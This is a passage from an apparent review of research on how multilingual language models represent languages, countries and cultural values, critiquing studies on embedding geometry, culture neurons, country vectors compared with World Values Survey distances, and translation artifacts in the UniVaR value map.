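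Middle layers matter more for concept vectors because languages share the most there. In those layers, isotropy had almost no relation to data volume in Llama and Qwen. Crowding was related to data volume, but it hardly affects concept vectors because they are differences between text representations. Low isotropy therefore probably distorts value vectors less than the final-layer results suggest.

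A bigger weakness is that all 17 languages in the three lowest tiers are spoken mainly in Africa, while the 13 in the top two are European languages and Turkish. Data volume in this sample therefore can't be separated from region, and can be only partly separated from language family and culture. Meyer and Buys say that the relationship also holds among the languages in Latin script, but they don't claim that data volume is the main cause. Amharic, the only language in another script, shares no tokens with the other 29, and its geometry was unusual for its tier in every part of the network.

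Meyer and Buys also tried to repair the geometry. They trained all nine models further on ten African languages, one language at a time, and compared ordinary training with two versions that added a penalty, one for high cosine similarity between tokens in the final layer and the other for low isotropy in that layer.

Both worked as intended. The first lowered average cosine similarity by 0.18 to 0.69, while ordinary training changed it by about 0.1 at most. But lowering it hardly improved the models' answers. On tests of inference, knowledge and mathematics in the ten languages, Gemma 3 12B scored 33.0% before the extra training, 36.3% after ordinary training and 36.4% with the cosine penalty. The largest gain from the penalty was 0.4 points, in Gemma 3 4B, and models below 4 billion parameters gained almost nothing. So crowding looks more like a symptom of scarce data than the main reason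 models do badly in these languages. The penalties barely affected the earlier layers, though, so the experiment barely tested the layers where concept vectors work best.

### A map of 106 languages from model weights

If data volume dominated the geometry completely, a map of languages taken from inside a model would show little trace of language families. Shamrai and Hamolia (2025), in *Deep Language Geometry*, made such a map for 106 languages from a model's *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts. Their idea is that two languages are close if they rely on the same weights. They estimated how much the error in a layer's output would grow if one weight were set to zero:

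$$E_q=\frac{w_q^2}{2\,[H^{-1}]_{qq}}$$

Here $w_q$ is the weight, and the matrix *H* describes how the layer's inputs vary together when the model reads text in a given language. The method then has three steps:

1. Mark each weight with 1 if its importance for the language is above the median, and with 0 otherwise.
2. Count the weights on which two languages have different marks. This count is their distance.
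3. Repeat this with three models and three collections of text, and average the nine distance matrices.

Shamrai and Hamolia used about 524,000 tokens of text for each language, so sample size can't explain the differences. But the models had been trained on far more text in some languages than in others.

An algorithm sorted the languages into clusters to test whether the map matches known language families. On an index where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, the agreement was 0.116 for 18 broad groups such as Indo-European and 0.434 for 35 branches such as Germanic or Slavic. The first score is low partly because the families are uneven in size, and splitting Indo-European into several sensible clusters counts as an error.

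The paper also reports that 76% of languages belonged to the most common family in their cluster, but even random clusters would reach at least 57%, because about 60 of the 106 languages are Indo-European. Many languages also lay almost as close to another cluster as to their own.

Contact instead of descent may explain why some languages are misplaced. Tajik, an Iranian language, sits beside the Turkic languages of Central Asia, and Latvian and Lithuanian connect to the group that includes Estonian and Finnish. Vietnamese lies near Chinese despite its Latin alphabet. Other misplacements may be errors, since Shamrai and Hamolia warn that the models' poor handling of low-resource languages can distort the map. They did not test data volume as an explanation. The map recovers branches moderately well and broad families poorly, so relatedness is still visible even in models with very unequal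 training data.

The trace is clearer for grammar. In *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) found directions in one language that control a grammatical choice, such as "is" or "are" after "the man near the cabinet", and used them to change the model's choice in other languages. Across four models and 15 languages, the directions worked better between languages with similar grammar for all three constructions they tested.

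Training data volume could also be estimated for one of the models, mGPT. Each language received a score for how well directions transferred to and from it. This score correlated at 0.59, 0.85 and 0.75 with how typical the language's grammar was of the sample, and at 0.23, 0.72 and 0.20 with its amount of training text. These correlations rest on only 7 to 13 languages, and the sample leaves out very low-resource languages such as Wolof, where scarce data should matter most. Still, this is the best evidence here against treating data volume as the whole explanation, and it concerns directions, as the studies of value vectors do.

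### Swapping the dominant language

Within a single model, data volume and relatedness are hard to separate because languages less closely related to English often also have less training text. Guo and colleagues therefore compared two models with different dominant languages. LLaMA-2's training text is about 90% English and Baichuan2's is about 55% Chinese, but both have 7 billion parameters and nearly the same design.

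Guo and colleagues measured how well each model's activations predict brain activity. They used an existing dataset in which 112 people listened to *The Little Prince* in a brain scanner, 49 in English, 35 in Chinese and 28 in French. They fed the same text to each model and fitted a regression from its activations to the signal at each point in the brain's language areas. They then tested the regression on parts of the story they had not used to fit it. Each score below is a fraction of the best score possible given the noise in the scans.

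| | English | Chinese | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B (mostly English) | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Baichuan2 7B (mostly Chinese) | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| BLOOM 7B (multilingual) | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

Each of the first two models does best in its dominant language. The abstract gives English as Baichuan2's worst language, but French is slightly worse in the paper's table.

A simple model shows why the swap is informative. Suppose the score of model *m* in language $\ell$ is

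$$s_{m\ell}=q_m+a_\ell+f_{m\ell}$$

where $q_m$ is the model's general quality, $a_\ell$ is anything fixed about the language or its recordings, and $f_{m\ell}$ is how well this model suits this language. Take the English advantage in LLaMA-2 and subtract the English advantage in Baichuan2:

$$(0.85-0.50)-(0.59-0.85)=0.61$$

Both $q_m$ and $a_\ell$ cancel, so the result can't come from a special property of English, the quality of the Chinese translation, or the use of a different laboratory to scan each group. Any of these could produce a correlation across languages within LLaMA-2.

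The remaining explanation is the fit between model and language, and training share is only one part of that fit. The tokenizers also differ, as the counts for Chinese show. Each language's grammatical distance from the dominant language changes between models too, with Chinese distant from LLaMA-2's main language and English equally distant from Baichuan2's. The reversal alone therefore can't rule out typology, despite the paper's title.

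French helps separate the effects of typology and training data volume. French and Chinese each make up less than 0.2% of LLaMA-2's training text, yet the model scores 0.70 in French and 0.50 in Chinese. French is much closer to English on Grambank (a distance of 0.21, against 0.48 for Chinese). This favours typology, although French also shares many words with English and fits the tokenizer better. The Baichuan2 results go against typology. French is slightly closer to Chinese than English is but scores lower, probably because Baichuan2 saw less French than English.

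Guo and colleagues' paper has "not typology" in its title but reports a Grambank coefficient of −0.41. The coefficient comes from a regression for the English-dominant models, whose fit to the brain falls as grammatical distance from English grows, even after controlling for training share. The title refers to the larger pattern, in which the best-fitting language changes with the training mix. Guo and colleagues conclude that both factors contribute and that training share explains more. They report partial correlations of −0.34 for typology and −0.47 for training share, though the second should presumably be positive if more text improves the fit.

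Neither estimate is strong evidence. With three languages, the regression has about one degree of freedom left for the effect of distance, and distance is almost inseparable from training share in the English-dominant models (absolute correlation of 0.89). Resampling whole languages gave an interval from −0.78 to −0.09 for the coefficient, but three languages allow only ten different resamples. In the multilingual models, the coefficient was −0.08 and not distinguishable from zero. A fairer title for the paper would attribute the geometry mostly to training data and perhaps also to typology.

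The typological effect was also 2.3 times as steep in a frontal brain region associated with grammar as in a temporal region associated with word meaning. If that holds for more languages, it would fit the strong typological pattern that Boguraev and colleagues found for grammar and suggest that typology matters less for concepts such as fairness.

### From language geometry to value concepts

These mechanisms should also affect value vectors, because a model tokenizes and processes the word for "fair" like any other word, though none of these experiments measures values. Even if speakers of a low-resource language hold the same beliefs about fairness as other people, the fairness vector in that language will probably be noisier, may form at a later layer and may line up less well with vectors from other languages.

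The size of these effects does not carry over to value representations, because crowding, shared weights and fit to brain activity describe how a model handles a language as a whole. A model can handle a language badly but still pick up a particular moral contrast. For example, BLOOMZ's toxicity vector for Chichewa worked fairly well. Data volume is also a poor explanation for a gap that appears for only one concept. If Swahili and English differ more on fairness than on truthfulness, and the two sets of vectors are equally reliable, the small amount of Swahili text doesn't explain the difference. The kind of text might, for example if much of it is religious.

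Comparing fairness vectors in LLaMA-2 and Baichuan2 would be a cleaner test than the earlier comparison of LLaMA2 with BLOOMZ, because the two models are more closely matched. However, more Chinese training text also means more text by Chinese writers, so a change in the fairness vector could come from the amount of Chinese or from the opinions in it. This problem matters less for grammar than for values. Training on translations of the same texts would keep the opinions constant. Harrasse and colleagues already have such models, trained on simple stories translated into all five languages, with English making up between 20% and 90% of the text. Computing fairness vectors in them would show how much quantity alone can change the representation of a value, although models with four layers and 68 million parameters may be too small to represent fairness well.

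## Country representations compared with survey distances

*The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) compares the geometry of three models directly with the WVS, but for countries instead of languages. The prompts are all in English and name different countries.

### From scenarios to country vectors

The prompts come from CultureLens, a set of 9,261 everyday scenarios covering 75 countries. Arif and colleagues took social norms from the Cultural Atlas, an online collection of country profiles, and had a language model write a situation and a question for each norm. In one scenario, a guest at a birthday party hands the host a wrapped present, and the question is what the host should do with it. A separate sentence in the prompt sets the scene in Indonesia, where, according to the atlas, people do not open gifts immediately.

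They computed one vector per country in three steps:

1. Feed the model each of the country's scenarios, including the sentence that names the country, and record the activation at the last position before the answer begins.
2. Average these activations over the country's scenarios, of which there are about 120.
3. Subtract the average over all 75 countries, which leaves only how this country differs from the rest.

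The distance between two countries is the cosine distance between their vectors.

The seventh wave of the WVS covers 43 of the 75 countries, or 903 pairs. For each country, Arif and colleagues averaged the answers to 33 questions on family, religion, authority, trust, tolerance, gender roles and politics. They added the two Inglehart–Welzel dimensions, rescaled all 35 numbers to have the same average and spread across countries, and again used cosine distance. Cosine distance doesn't change when all of a country's numbers are multiplied by the same positive amount, so a country 0.5 above average on religion and 0.5 below on tolerance would be at a distance of 0 from one 2 above and 2 below, if both were average on everything else.

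### How well the distances match

Arif and colleagues ranked the 903 country pairs from closest to furthest on each measure and correlated the ranks. They also computed a partial correlation that controls for geographic distance and whether the two countries lie in different world regions or subregions.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen-3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer chosen in advance | 16 | 26 | 36 |
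| Correlation with survey | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| After removing geography | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.44 |
| Layer with the highest correlation | 8 | 40 | 26 |
| Correlation with survey | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| After removing geography | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.46 |

At the layers chosen in advance, every correlation has a permutation p-value of 0.0005, about the lowest possible with 2,000 shuffles. This is well below the stricter threshold of 0.008 that Quilodrán and colleagues suggest, so the correlations are unlikely to be due to chance.

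The correlations are modest, however. After controlling for geography, the model distances account for 5% to 6% of the remaining variation in survey distances in Llama and Gemma, and for 19% in Qwen. A measure that records only whether two countries are in the same world region has a correlation of 0.28 with the survey distances, as high as Gemma's.

Arif and colleagues do not use the stronger best-layer results as their main findings, because choosing a layer by its result favours layers that did well by chance. They had fixed layers 16, 26 and 36 in an exploratory run on separate scenarios. The best-layer results are still useful for comparing the models. All three do about equally well at their best layers, so Qwen's lead at the fixed layers is weak evidence that it represents values better.

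The models' distances between countries match one another more closely than they match the survey distances. Over all 2,775 pairs of the 75 countries, the distances correlate at 0.86 between Llama and Qwen, and at 0.70 between Gemma and each of the other two. Arif and colleagues think this is most likely because all three models learned from similar descriptions of countries. If so, much of what the models share comes from how texts describe countries, which differs from what people in those countries tell interviewers.

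### The scenarios may explain part of the match

Differences between the scenarios could also explain these correlations, because each country's scenarios come from norms in its own profile. If the profiles of Thailand and Indonesia both included many norms about hierarchy, for example, more of their scenarios would involve bosses and elders, and their vectors would be similar even if the country names had no effect. Countries with similar survey answers probably have similar norms, so this could produce a correlation with the survey. It could also make the models' results agree, since they were all given the same scenarios.

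The results by layer give some support to this suspicion. Llama matches the survey best at layer 8. In a separate test, Arif and colleagues used Llama's activations to predict whether it would reject a false claim about a country's customs, and naming the country improved the prediction only from layers 10 to 14 onwards. This evidence is not conclusive, because the name could affect earlier activations without improving the prediction.

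A better test would place the same situations in every country. A simpler one would take each scenario's activation with the country name and subtract its activation without the name. Arif and colleagues use this difference in other analyses, but not in the survey comparison.

### The United States as the default country

One of those analyses measures how far naming a country moves the model's activations. If $h_0$ is the activation for a scenario with no country and $h_k$ is the activation when the prompt names country *k*, the size of the shift is

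$$\sigma_k=\frac{\|h_k-h_0\|}{\|h_0\|}$$

averaged over the country's scenarios. A small shift means that the model was already close to where the name would put it. The United States had the smallest shift of the 75 countries in all three models, at between 0.52 and 0.73 of the average for countries outside the English-speaking group of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. Frequent mention in the training text probably isn't the whole reason, because Canada was always among the three smallest.

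The models' advice fits this pattern. When the prompt named no country, answers matched the documented norm 22 to 26 percentage points more often for the five English-speaking countries than for the others. Naming the country reduced the gap to 7 to 9 points. It also increased the share of matching answers more for countries with larger shifts, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.65. But every prompt was in English, so the default could be different in Chinese or Arabic.

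In *CulTrace*, Yu, Arora and colleagues (2025) found a different default in Llama-3.1-8B. They trained a second model to describe the first one's activations in words, layer by layer, as it answered English questions about everyday life in ten countries. When a description named the wrong culture, it most often named Japan, whichever country the question was about. For Gemma-3-4B, the usual error was the United States. The two studies may be measuring different things, since a model could associate questions about culture with Japan but base ordinary advice on American habits. The second model could also have its own bias towards Japan.

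### What naming a country can't test

The survey comparison shows that models learn enough from text to reproduce part of how countries differ in values. The culture hypothesis depends on this, because a model that had not learned these differences could not reflect them in any language. But the comparison does not show that a prompt in Indonesian makes a model express Indonesian values, or that the fairness vectors of two languages are close when their speakers agree. To test that, researchers would have to vary the language without naming a country.

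Arif and colleagues also did not control for language relatedness or data volume. They controlled for geographic distance, but this does not remove the effect of relatedness. Australia and Canada, for example, are far apart but give similar survey answers, so if a model also represents them as similar, the pair raises the partial correlation. Either their shared language or their shared values could explain the similarity in the model. This is a serious gap because Claessens and colleagues estimate that survey values closely follow the family tree of languages.

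Data volume here would mean the amount of English text about a country, not the amount of text in its language. It may matter because models seem to identify less-represented countries later. Yu and colleagues decoded descriptions of countries from Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers. On average, the descriptions first named the right country at layer 12.8 for China, 13.2 for the United States and 21.9 for Algeria. In earlier layers, the descriptions for Algeria often mentioned North Africa, France or Morocco. Arif and colleagues measured Llama's distances at layer 16, so Algeria's vector there may partly reflect its region. Adding the amount of English text about each country to the regression would show whether it affects how well the model's distances match the survey's.

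### Knowing a culture and adopting its values

Country vectors bear only on whether a model can describe what people in a culture usually do or believe. They don't show whether it applies that culture's values without being told to, for example when someone asks for advice in Indonesian and never mentions Indonesia.

Models that can identify a country's norms do not always follow them when giving advice, even when the prompt names the country. When Arif and colleagues had models choose between two options, the models picked the one that fitted the documented norm in 76% to 87% of scenarios. When the models wrote their own advice, only 58% to 75% of answers fitted the norm, as judged by two other language models.

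The gap was much larger when the prompt also included a false claim about the country, such as that Indonesians open gifts immediately. The share of answers that fit the country's norms fell to 18% in Llama, 16% in Gemma and 43% in Qwen. The models still had the correct information. For scenarios that Llama had answered correctly from the country name alone, only 26% of its answers fit the norm when the prompt included the false claim, but 89% did when Arif and colleagues blocked the model's access to the claim.

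The distances between Llama's country vectors hardly reflected this change. They correlated with the original distances at 0.95 when the prompt stated the true norm and at 0.96 when it stated the false one, although 93% of answers fitted the documented norm in the first case and 18% in the second. So a model's geometry can match a survey equally well whether its advice follows the country's customs or contradicts them. Qwen's distances changed more under a false norm (correlation 0.86) than under a true one (0.94), and Qwen also rejected false norms most often.

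Language alone seems to be a weaker cue than a country's name. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın et al., 2026) compared prompts that state the cultural context with prompts that only imply it through their language. Stating the context improved the answers by more than 10% in most of the models tested. A model can therefore contain information about what is usual in Indonesia that doesn't affect its answers when a user simply writes in Indonesian. This is a reason to expect comparisons between languages to show a weaker link with culture than comparisons between named countries.

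### Whether culture and language come apart inside models

If a model handles culture and language with the same internal parts, a prompt's language might be enough to evoke cultural values. Otherwise, those values might depend on explicit information about the country. Several studies have looked for the parts that handle culture and language among *neurons*, the individual units in a model's layers.

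Namazifard and Galke (2025), in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, measured how often each neuron was active on Wikipedia text in English, German, Danish, Chinese, Russian and Persian. They converted the six frequencies into shares $p_k$ that add up to 1 and computed the entropy

$$H=-\sum_{k=1}^{6}p_k\log p_k$$

A neuron's entropy is 0 if it is active in only one language and about 1.79 if it is equally active in all six. The 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy counted as language neurons. The researchers repeated the procedure with cultural texts, including proverbs, poetry and survey statements, to find culture neurons, and removed those that were also language neurons.

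Across four models, an average of 57% of the culture neurons remained. Switching off only these did about 76% as much damage to the models' predictions of cultural text as switching off all the culture neurons. Namazifard and Galke conclude that culture and language are largely separable.

The evidence for this is weak because each culture in the study has its own language, so Persian culture and the Persian language always appear together. Subtracting neurons found with Wikipedia from neurons found with proverbs and poetry could leave neurons that respond to a style of Persian, such as verse or informal language. Texts about Iran in English, or German texts from both Germany and Austria, would be a better test.

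In *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025) could not reproduce the result in Gemma-3-12B. Switching off neurons chosen by Namazifard and Galke's method barely changed the model's answers to cultural questions. Yamamoto and colleagues suggest that these neurons mainly respond to token patterns typical of a culture's texts.

They instead chose neurons by their effect on answers. Each neuron's score is its activation multiplied by how fast the probability of the correct answer changes with that activation, which approximates how much the probability would fall without the neuron. They subtracted the neuron's score when the model was given the same answer options without the question, and excluded neurons that respond only to country names. Fewer than 1% of neurons remained, mostly in early and middle layers. In Gemma-3-12B,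 switching them off reduced accuracy on questions about everyday life in 16 cultures from 64% to 38% (guessing gives 25%). Switching off the same number of randomly chosen neurons left accuracy at 64%.

In this study, culture was partly separable from language. Yamamoto and colleagues identified the neurons using English questions, but switching them off also made the models worse at answering in the cultures' own languages. Neurons specific to one country also affected related countries. Switching off the Mexican neurons hurt performance most on questions about Mexico and, on average, next most on questions about Spain. Mexico and Spain share both a language and a history, so this result could reflect either. But the strongest neuron for Iran also contributed to answers about Azerbaijan, whose main language is Turkic, not Iranian. This is evidence from only one neuron, but it fits culture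 or contact better than language relatedness.

The results are weaker for values than for customs and facts. Yamamoto and colleagues also had the models predict each country's most common answers to WVS questions. Switching off the general culture neurons made these predictions significantly worse in only three of six models, and slightly better in two. The country-specific neurons also had a less clear effect on etiquette questions.

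Other studies locate culture in models without separating it from language. Yu and colleagues used only English questions, so their study can't show whether models represent the two separately. They cite Zou, Jiao and Hu (2026), who used sparse autoencoders, a type of network that finds features, and showed that disturbing the deeper layers harmed cultural knowledge most. That result doesn't show whether models use the same features for language.

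The most direct design is to vary language and country independently, as Cho, Lee and colleagues (2025) did with Gemma 2 2B in *Language over Content*. They asked 50 questions about each of seven countries in each of the countries' languages, so the model received questions about Spain in Korean, for example. For each set of questions, they recorded which features the model used and how strongly these features influenced one another, then measured how much these overlapped between two sets, on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap was 0.04 to 0.60 for questions in the same language about different countries, but never more than 0.03 for questions about the same country in different languages.

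Cho and colleagues conclude that cultural knowledge lies mainly in language-dependent pathways, but their measure covers everything the model does to process a question and produce the next word. Spanish and Korean would probably overlap very little on arithmetic questions too, and the study doesn't make that comparison. Some of the results are also hard to attribute to culture. In South Korean, questions about the United States and China overlapped by 0.50, but questions about South and North Korea overlapped by only 0.10.

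Veselovsky and colleagues changed the model's activations and found the opposite. A vector that made answers fit a particular culture also worked in other languages and on other tasks. This result is better evidence about cultural knowledge than Cho and colleagues' overlaps, because a component shared across languages can control which country an answer fits even if most of the surrounding computation is specific to one language. The result suggests that culture and language can be separated in the model, at least when a researcher supplies the cultural signal.

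## A map of values learned from model answers

Studies of activations have to leave out commercial models such as ChatGPT. In *High-Dimension Human Value Representation in Large Language Models*, Cahyawijaya, Chen and colleagues (2025) avoided this limit by using models' written answers. They first posted the work in 2024, so the models are old by now. Their tool, UniVaR, turns a question and a model's answer into a vector, and they used these vectors to map 25 languages. The map places Arabic near Indonesian and Malay, and Chinese near Japanese and Korean. The way they built the map could produce some of this apparent cultural grouping without any difference in values.

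### From questions to vectors

The data came from four steps:

1. Collect 87 values, such as individualism versus collectivism, from the WVS, Hofstede's scales and other research on values.
2. Have language models write about 50 questions for each value without naming a country, and remove irrelevant ones by hand. This left 4,296 questions. One asks whether you would put your own needs or your community's first.
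3. Paraphrase each question four times, which gives 21,480 versions, and translate them all with the open translation model NLLB-200.
4. Put the questions to each chat model in the languages it supports, and translate the questions and answers back into English with the same translation model.

Eight chat models supplied about a million question–answer pairs for training, in only 11 of the 25 languages. The other 14, including Korean and Malay, appeared only in the tests and on the map, which also included seven more models.

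Cahyawijaya and colleagues then trained an existing text encoder further on these pairs. They counted each combination of model and language as a separate value system, so ChatGPT in English and ChatGPT in Chinese are two systems. For each system *i* in a batch, the encoder receives two sets of question–answer pairs and computes a vector for each, $Z_i$ and $Z'_i$. Training minimises

$$L=-\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\log\frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(Z_i,Z'_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{B}e^{\mathrm{sim}(Z_i,Z'_j)/\tau}}$$

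Here *B* is the batch size (64), sim measures similarity, and $\tau$ sets how much small differences in similarity count. If the encoder can't tell any systems apart, the fraction is 1/64 and *L* is about 4.2. As two sets from the same system become more similar to each other than to the rest, *L* falls towards 0.

The formula contains no measure of values. The encoder can lower *L* using any trait that is constant within a system and differs between systems. That trait could be a moral outlook, but it could also be a habit of writing long answers, a stock phrase or a recurring translation error. Cahyawijaya and colleagues recognise this problem and rely on paraphrasing and translation into English to remove traits unrelated to values.

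This makes the method partly circular. Even if a model held exactly the same values in English and Chinese, training would still reward the encoder for separating the two languages. Finding languages in different regions of the map is therefore not evidence that their values differ. The arrangement of the regions is more informative, because the training objective does not specify that Chinese should be closer to Japanese than to Arabic.

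### Identifying who wrote an answer

To test the vectors, Cahyawijaya and colleagues used new questions based on the WVS, two other value questionnaires and ValuePrism, a large dataset of situations and the values they involve. They tried to identify which of 127 combinations of model and language had produced each answer, using either the 50 answers with the nearest vectors or a linear classifier trained on the vectors. LaBSE, the best of the ordinary encoders, was designed to give a sentence and its translation similar vectors.

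| | Nearest neighbours | Linear classifier | Linear classifier, correct system among its top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.8% | 0.8% | 7.8% |
| UniVaR's encoder before the extra training | 1.0% | 7.1% | 33.3% |
| LaBSE | 4.0% | 11.8% | 47.5% |
| UniVaR | 20.4% | 18.7% | 61.7% |

UniVaR scores five times as high as LaBSE in the nearest-neighbour test, but only UniVaR was trained to separate these systems. The linear classifier is trained on labelled examples whichever encoder it uses, and with it UniVaR's lead shrinks to 18.7% against 11.8%. Ordinary encoders therefore contain much of the information that identifies the source.

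A score of 20% is also hard to interpret because each label combines a language with a model. There are 25 languages among the 127 combinations, so an encoder that always identified the language but picked the model at random would score about 20%. One that always identified the model but picked the language at random would score about 12%. UniVaR doesn't identify languages perfectly, because if it did, the right combination would nearly always be among its top ten. But the paper doesn't report accuracy for language and model separately, so the score could reflect recognition of either or both.

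The part of the map that comes from recognising models may have little to do with values. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, also fine-tuned text encoders to identify which model wrote an answer. The encoders reached 97.1% accuracy among five chat models, on questions that were not chosen for being about values. The models differed mainly in word choice, but the differences persisted after another model rewrote, translated or summarised the texts. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, paraphrased answers from eight models and removed formatting, capitals and punctuation. A classifier still identified the model in 56% of cases, against 12.5% by chance.

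Cahyawijaya and colleagues' best control for this used questions that don't involve values, such as a request to implement an algorithm in Python. UniVaR's accuracy fell from 20.4% to 2.6%, while the ordinary encoders scored between 2.6% and 6.6%. Some ordinary encoders still picked up cues to the answers' source, but UniVaR made little use of them.

It is not conclusive, though, because UniVaR was trained only on answers to value questions and may work badly on other kinds of text. The task also affects how recognisable a model is. Modarres and colleagues identified the model behind 95% of texts written to argue a point or give advice, but only 36% of texts written to reword something. Answers to value questions are mostly advice, so a closer control would use advice questions with no moral content, such as whether to buy a road bike or a mountain bike.

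### Which languages lie close together

Cahyawijaya and colleagues drew the map with UMAP, an algorithm that flattens vectors onto a plane while trying to keep near neighbours together. Distances between far-apart groups on the map mean little. Answers in the same language from different models mostly formed one cluster. Training did not require this, because it treated Chinese answers from ChatGLM and Aya as separate groups, just as it did Chinese and English answers.

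The paper names three groups of languages that lie close together. The last column shows how well the translation model handles each language, scored from 0 to 100 by how closely its English output matches human translations.

| Group | Language families | Translation score into English |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | Sino-Tibetan, Japonic, Koreanic | 56.2, 55.1, 56.1 |
| German, French, Spanish | Indo-European | 67.4, 68.1, 59.1 |
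| Indonesian, Malay, Arabic | Austronesian, Austronesian, Afro-Asiatic | 67.3, 67.8, 65.8 |

Cahyawijaya and colleagues attribute the groups to Confucian and Buddhist values, European values and Islamic values. The languages in the European group are close in both culture and ancestry, so either could explain why they group together. Relatedness doesn't explain the East Asian group, whose three languages belong to different families, but translation quality might. Apart from Quechua, these three languages have the lowest scores of any language on the map, and poor translations could resemble one another.

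Arabic's position near Indonesian and Malay is the best evidence that the map tracks culture. Arabic is unrelated to the other two and spoken far away from them, but most speakers of all three are Muslim. Translation quality doesn't explain the group, since German and French have similar scores and lie elsewhere on the map. The evidence is thin, because the Malay answers came from ChatGPT alone, and Indonesian and Malay are so similar that they hardly count as two cases. Persian would be a useful test because it is an Indo-European language spoken in mostly Muslim Iran, but the paper doesn't discuss its position.

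English lies relatively far from German, French, Spanish and Italian. If the map followed language relatedness, English would be close to German at least. Cahyawijaya and colleagues point out that the Inglehart–Welzel map also groups English-speaking countries separately. But English was the only language whose answers needed no translation, so traces of translation alone would also set it apart. The same doubt applies to the English concept vectors in LLaMA2.

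The paper shows its map beside the Inglehart–Welzel map for visual comparison, but gives no correlation between UniVaR's distances and survey distances like the one Arif and colleagues computed for country vectors. The groups appear for each of the four question sources separately, so they don't depend on one questionnaire. But all four sets were translated with the same model.

Cahyawijaya and colleagues also compared individual answers to see what distance on the map means. ChatGPT advised seeing a doctor when asked in English about getting vaccinated with an experimental product, but recommended vaccination when asked in Chinese. The researchers describe this difference as freedom of choice versus social responsibility. However, the English answer begins by explaining that an AI assistant can't give personal medical advice, which looks more like a result of post-training than a belief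 in free choice. The Chinese answer doesn't mention that the product is experimental, so the translated question may have omitted the word "experimental".

Another pair of answers goes against the usual stereotype. On whether to give all one's money to a noble cause, one model's English answer praised the sacrifice, while a different model's Chinese answer advised keeping some savings. Because the models differed, the contrast may not come from the language at all.

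### Traces of translation

Translating everything into English still leaves some signs of the original language. In *Found in Translation*, Rabinovich, Ordan and Wintner (2017) studied European Parliament speeches that professional translators had put into English. They ignored the content and counted sequences of three parts of speech, such as article, adjective, noun. Using these counts from 1,000-word passages, a classifier identified the source language out of 14 in 75.6% of cases (chance is 7.1%) and the language family (Germanic, Romance or Balto-Slavic) in 90.6%.

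When Rabinovich and colleagues grouped the translations by these counts, they recovered the three families, with Germanic and Romance closer to each other than to Balto-Slavic. Grammar that survives translation can therefore reveal part of a language family tree, even when all the text is in English. A learned map could put German, French and Spanish together for this reason, even if the answers expressed no shared European values.

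Machine translation also leaves traces of the source language. In *On the Influence of Machine Translation on Language Origin Obfuscation*, Murauer, Tschuggnall and Specht (2021) tested Google and Microsoft translations of text in nine languages, along with original English. For texts of 5 to 50 words, their classifier identified the source language in 34% of Google's translations and 44% of Microsoft's, compared with 10% for guessing. For texts of over 1,000 words, it was right more than 99% of the time. Original English was the easiest to recognise among the languages for which they give details. In the short-text Google test, the classifier correctly identified 178 English texts, compared with 57 German, 72 Dutch and 86 Spanish. Current translation systems probably leave fainter traces, but NLLB-200 is an older system, from 2022.

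Cahyawijaya and colleagues also used European Parliament speeches to test whether UniVaR picks up such traces. They measured how well encoders identified the source language of an English translation, so a low score is good.

| | Sentence alone | Sentence in a question–answer format |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary encoders | 12.3% to 17.6% | 13.8% to 27.0% |
| UniVaR | 8.4% | 17.1% |

UniVaR is less sensitive to translation than most of the other encoders, but its accuracy doubled when the text had the format used in its training. With that format, GloVe, one of the ordinary encoders, scored lower. The paper doesn't report chance accuracy, so it is unclear how much of the 17.1% is due to guessing. The test also uses single sentences, which contain fewer traces of translation than a long answer. It covers only European languages, so it can't show whether traces of Chinese or Arabic affect the map.

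Translation errors are a separate problem, and they could help explain why different models form one cluster per language. If NLLB-200 mistranslates a question into Chinese, every model tested in Chinese answers the same wrong question, and their answers become more alike. Amayuelas and colleagues describe a similar problem in their own study, which used one fixed translation per language and so mixed the effect of the language with that of the wording. UniVaR's paraphrased questions reduce the problem, but NLLB-200 translated those too.

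One result counts against translation into English as the whole explanation for the separation between languages. Answers from Aya, a multilingual model trained on a large amount of translated text, lay close together whatever the language. They were translated into English in the same way as the other models' answers, so if translation caused the separation, it should have separated Aya's answers too. But a model trained on translations may also write less idiomatically in each language, which would leave fewer traces of that language in the English.

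In another experiment, Cahyawijaya and colleagues trained Phi-2, a small English-language model, to prefer answers that two other models had given in Chinese over answers in English. Its average distance from the English reference answers rose from 3.5 to 8.3, and its distance from the Chinese ones fell from 9.7 to 5.0. This movement on the map could reflect a change in opinions or in style, because both changed. Its answer on how important it is for friends and family to be able to rely on you went from "not very important" to very important. The change in style shows in a later answer that laughing at jokes "can promote the promotion of friendship", which reads like a literal translation.

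A simple experiment would measure how much translation contributes to the map. Researchers could take a model's English answers, translate them into the other 24 languages and back, and train the encoder to tell the 25 versions apart. All the versions would express the same opinions, so any regions on the resulting map would come from translation.

### How names can pass for culture

Even a perfect translation keeps the names of people, places and institutions. *Beyond Surface Cues* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such cues matter in 89,253 stories, news reports and sentence completions about 18 occupations, such as nurse and lawyer. Twelve models generated the texts in English, French and Chinese.

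An automated system searched the stories and reports for cultural markers, short phrases such as "apple pie", "Monsieur Léon" or "Sichuan cuisine". Another language model rated each marker's relevance to the English, French and Chinese contexts from 1 to 7. The context matching the text's language always had the highest average rating. Its lead over the other two ranged from 2.4 points for English stories to 4.8 for French news. Taken alone, this would suggest that the models adapt their writing to the culture behind each language.

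Feng and colleagues then trained a classifier to identify the source language of a marker in three versions:

| Version of the marker | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original wording | 99.1% |
| Translated into English | 72.1% |
| Translated, with names replaced by a neutral word | 55.8% |
| Chance | 33.3% |

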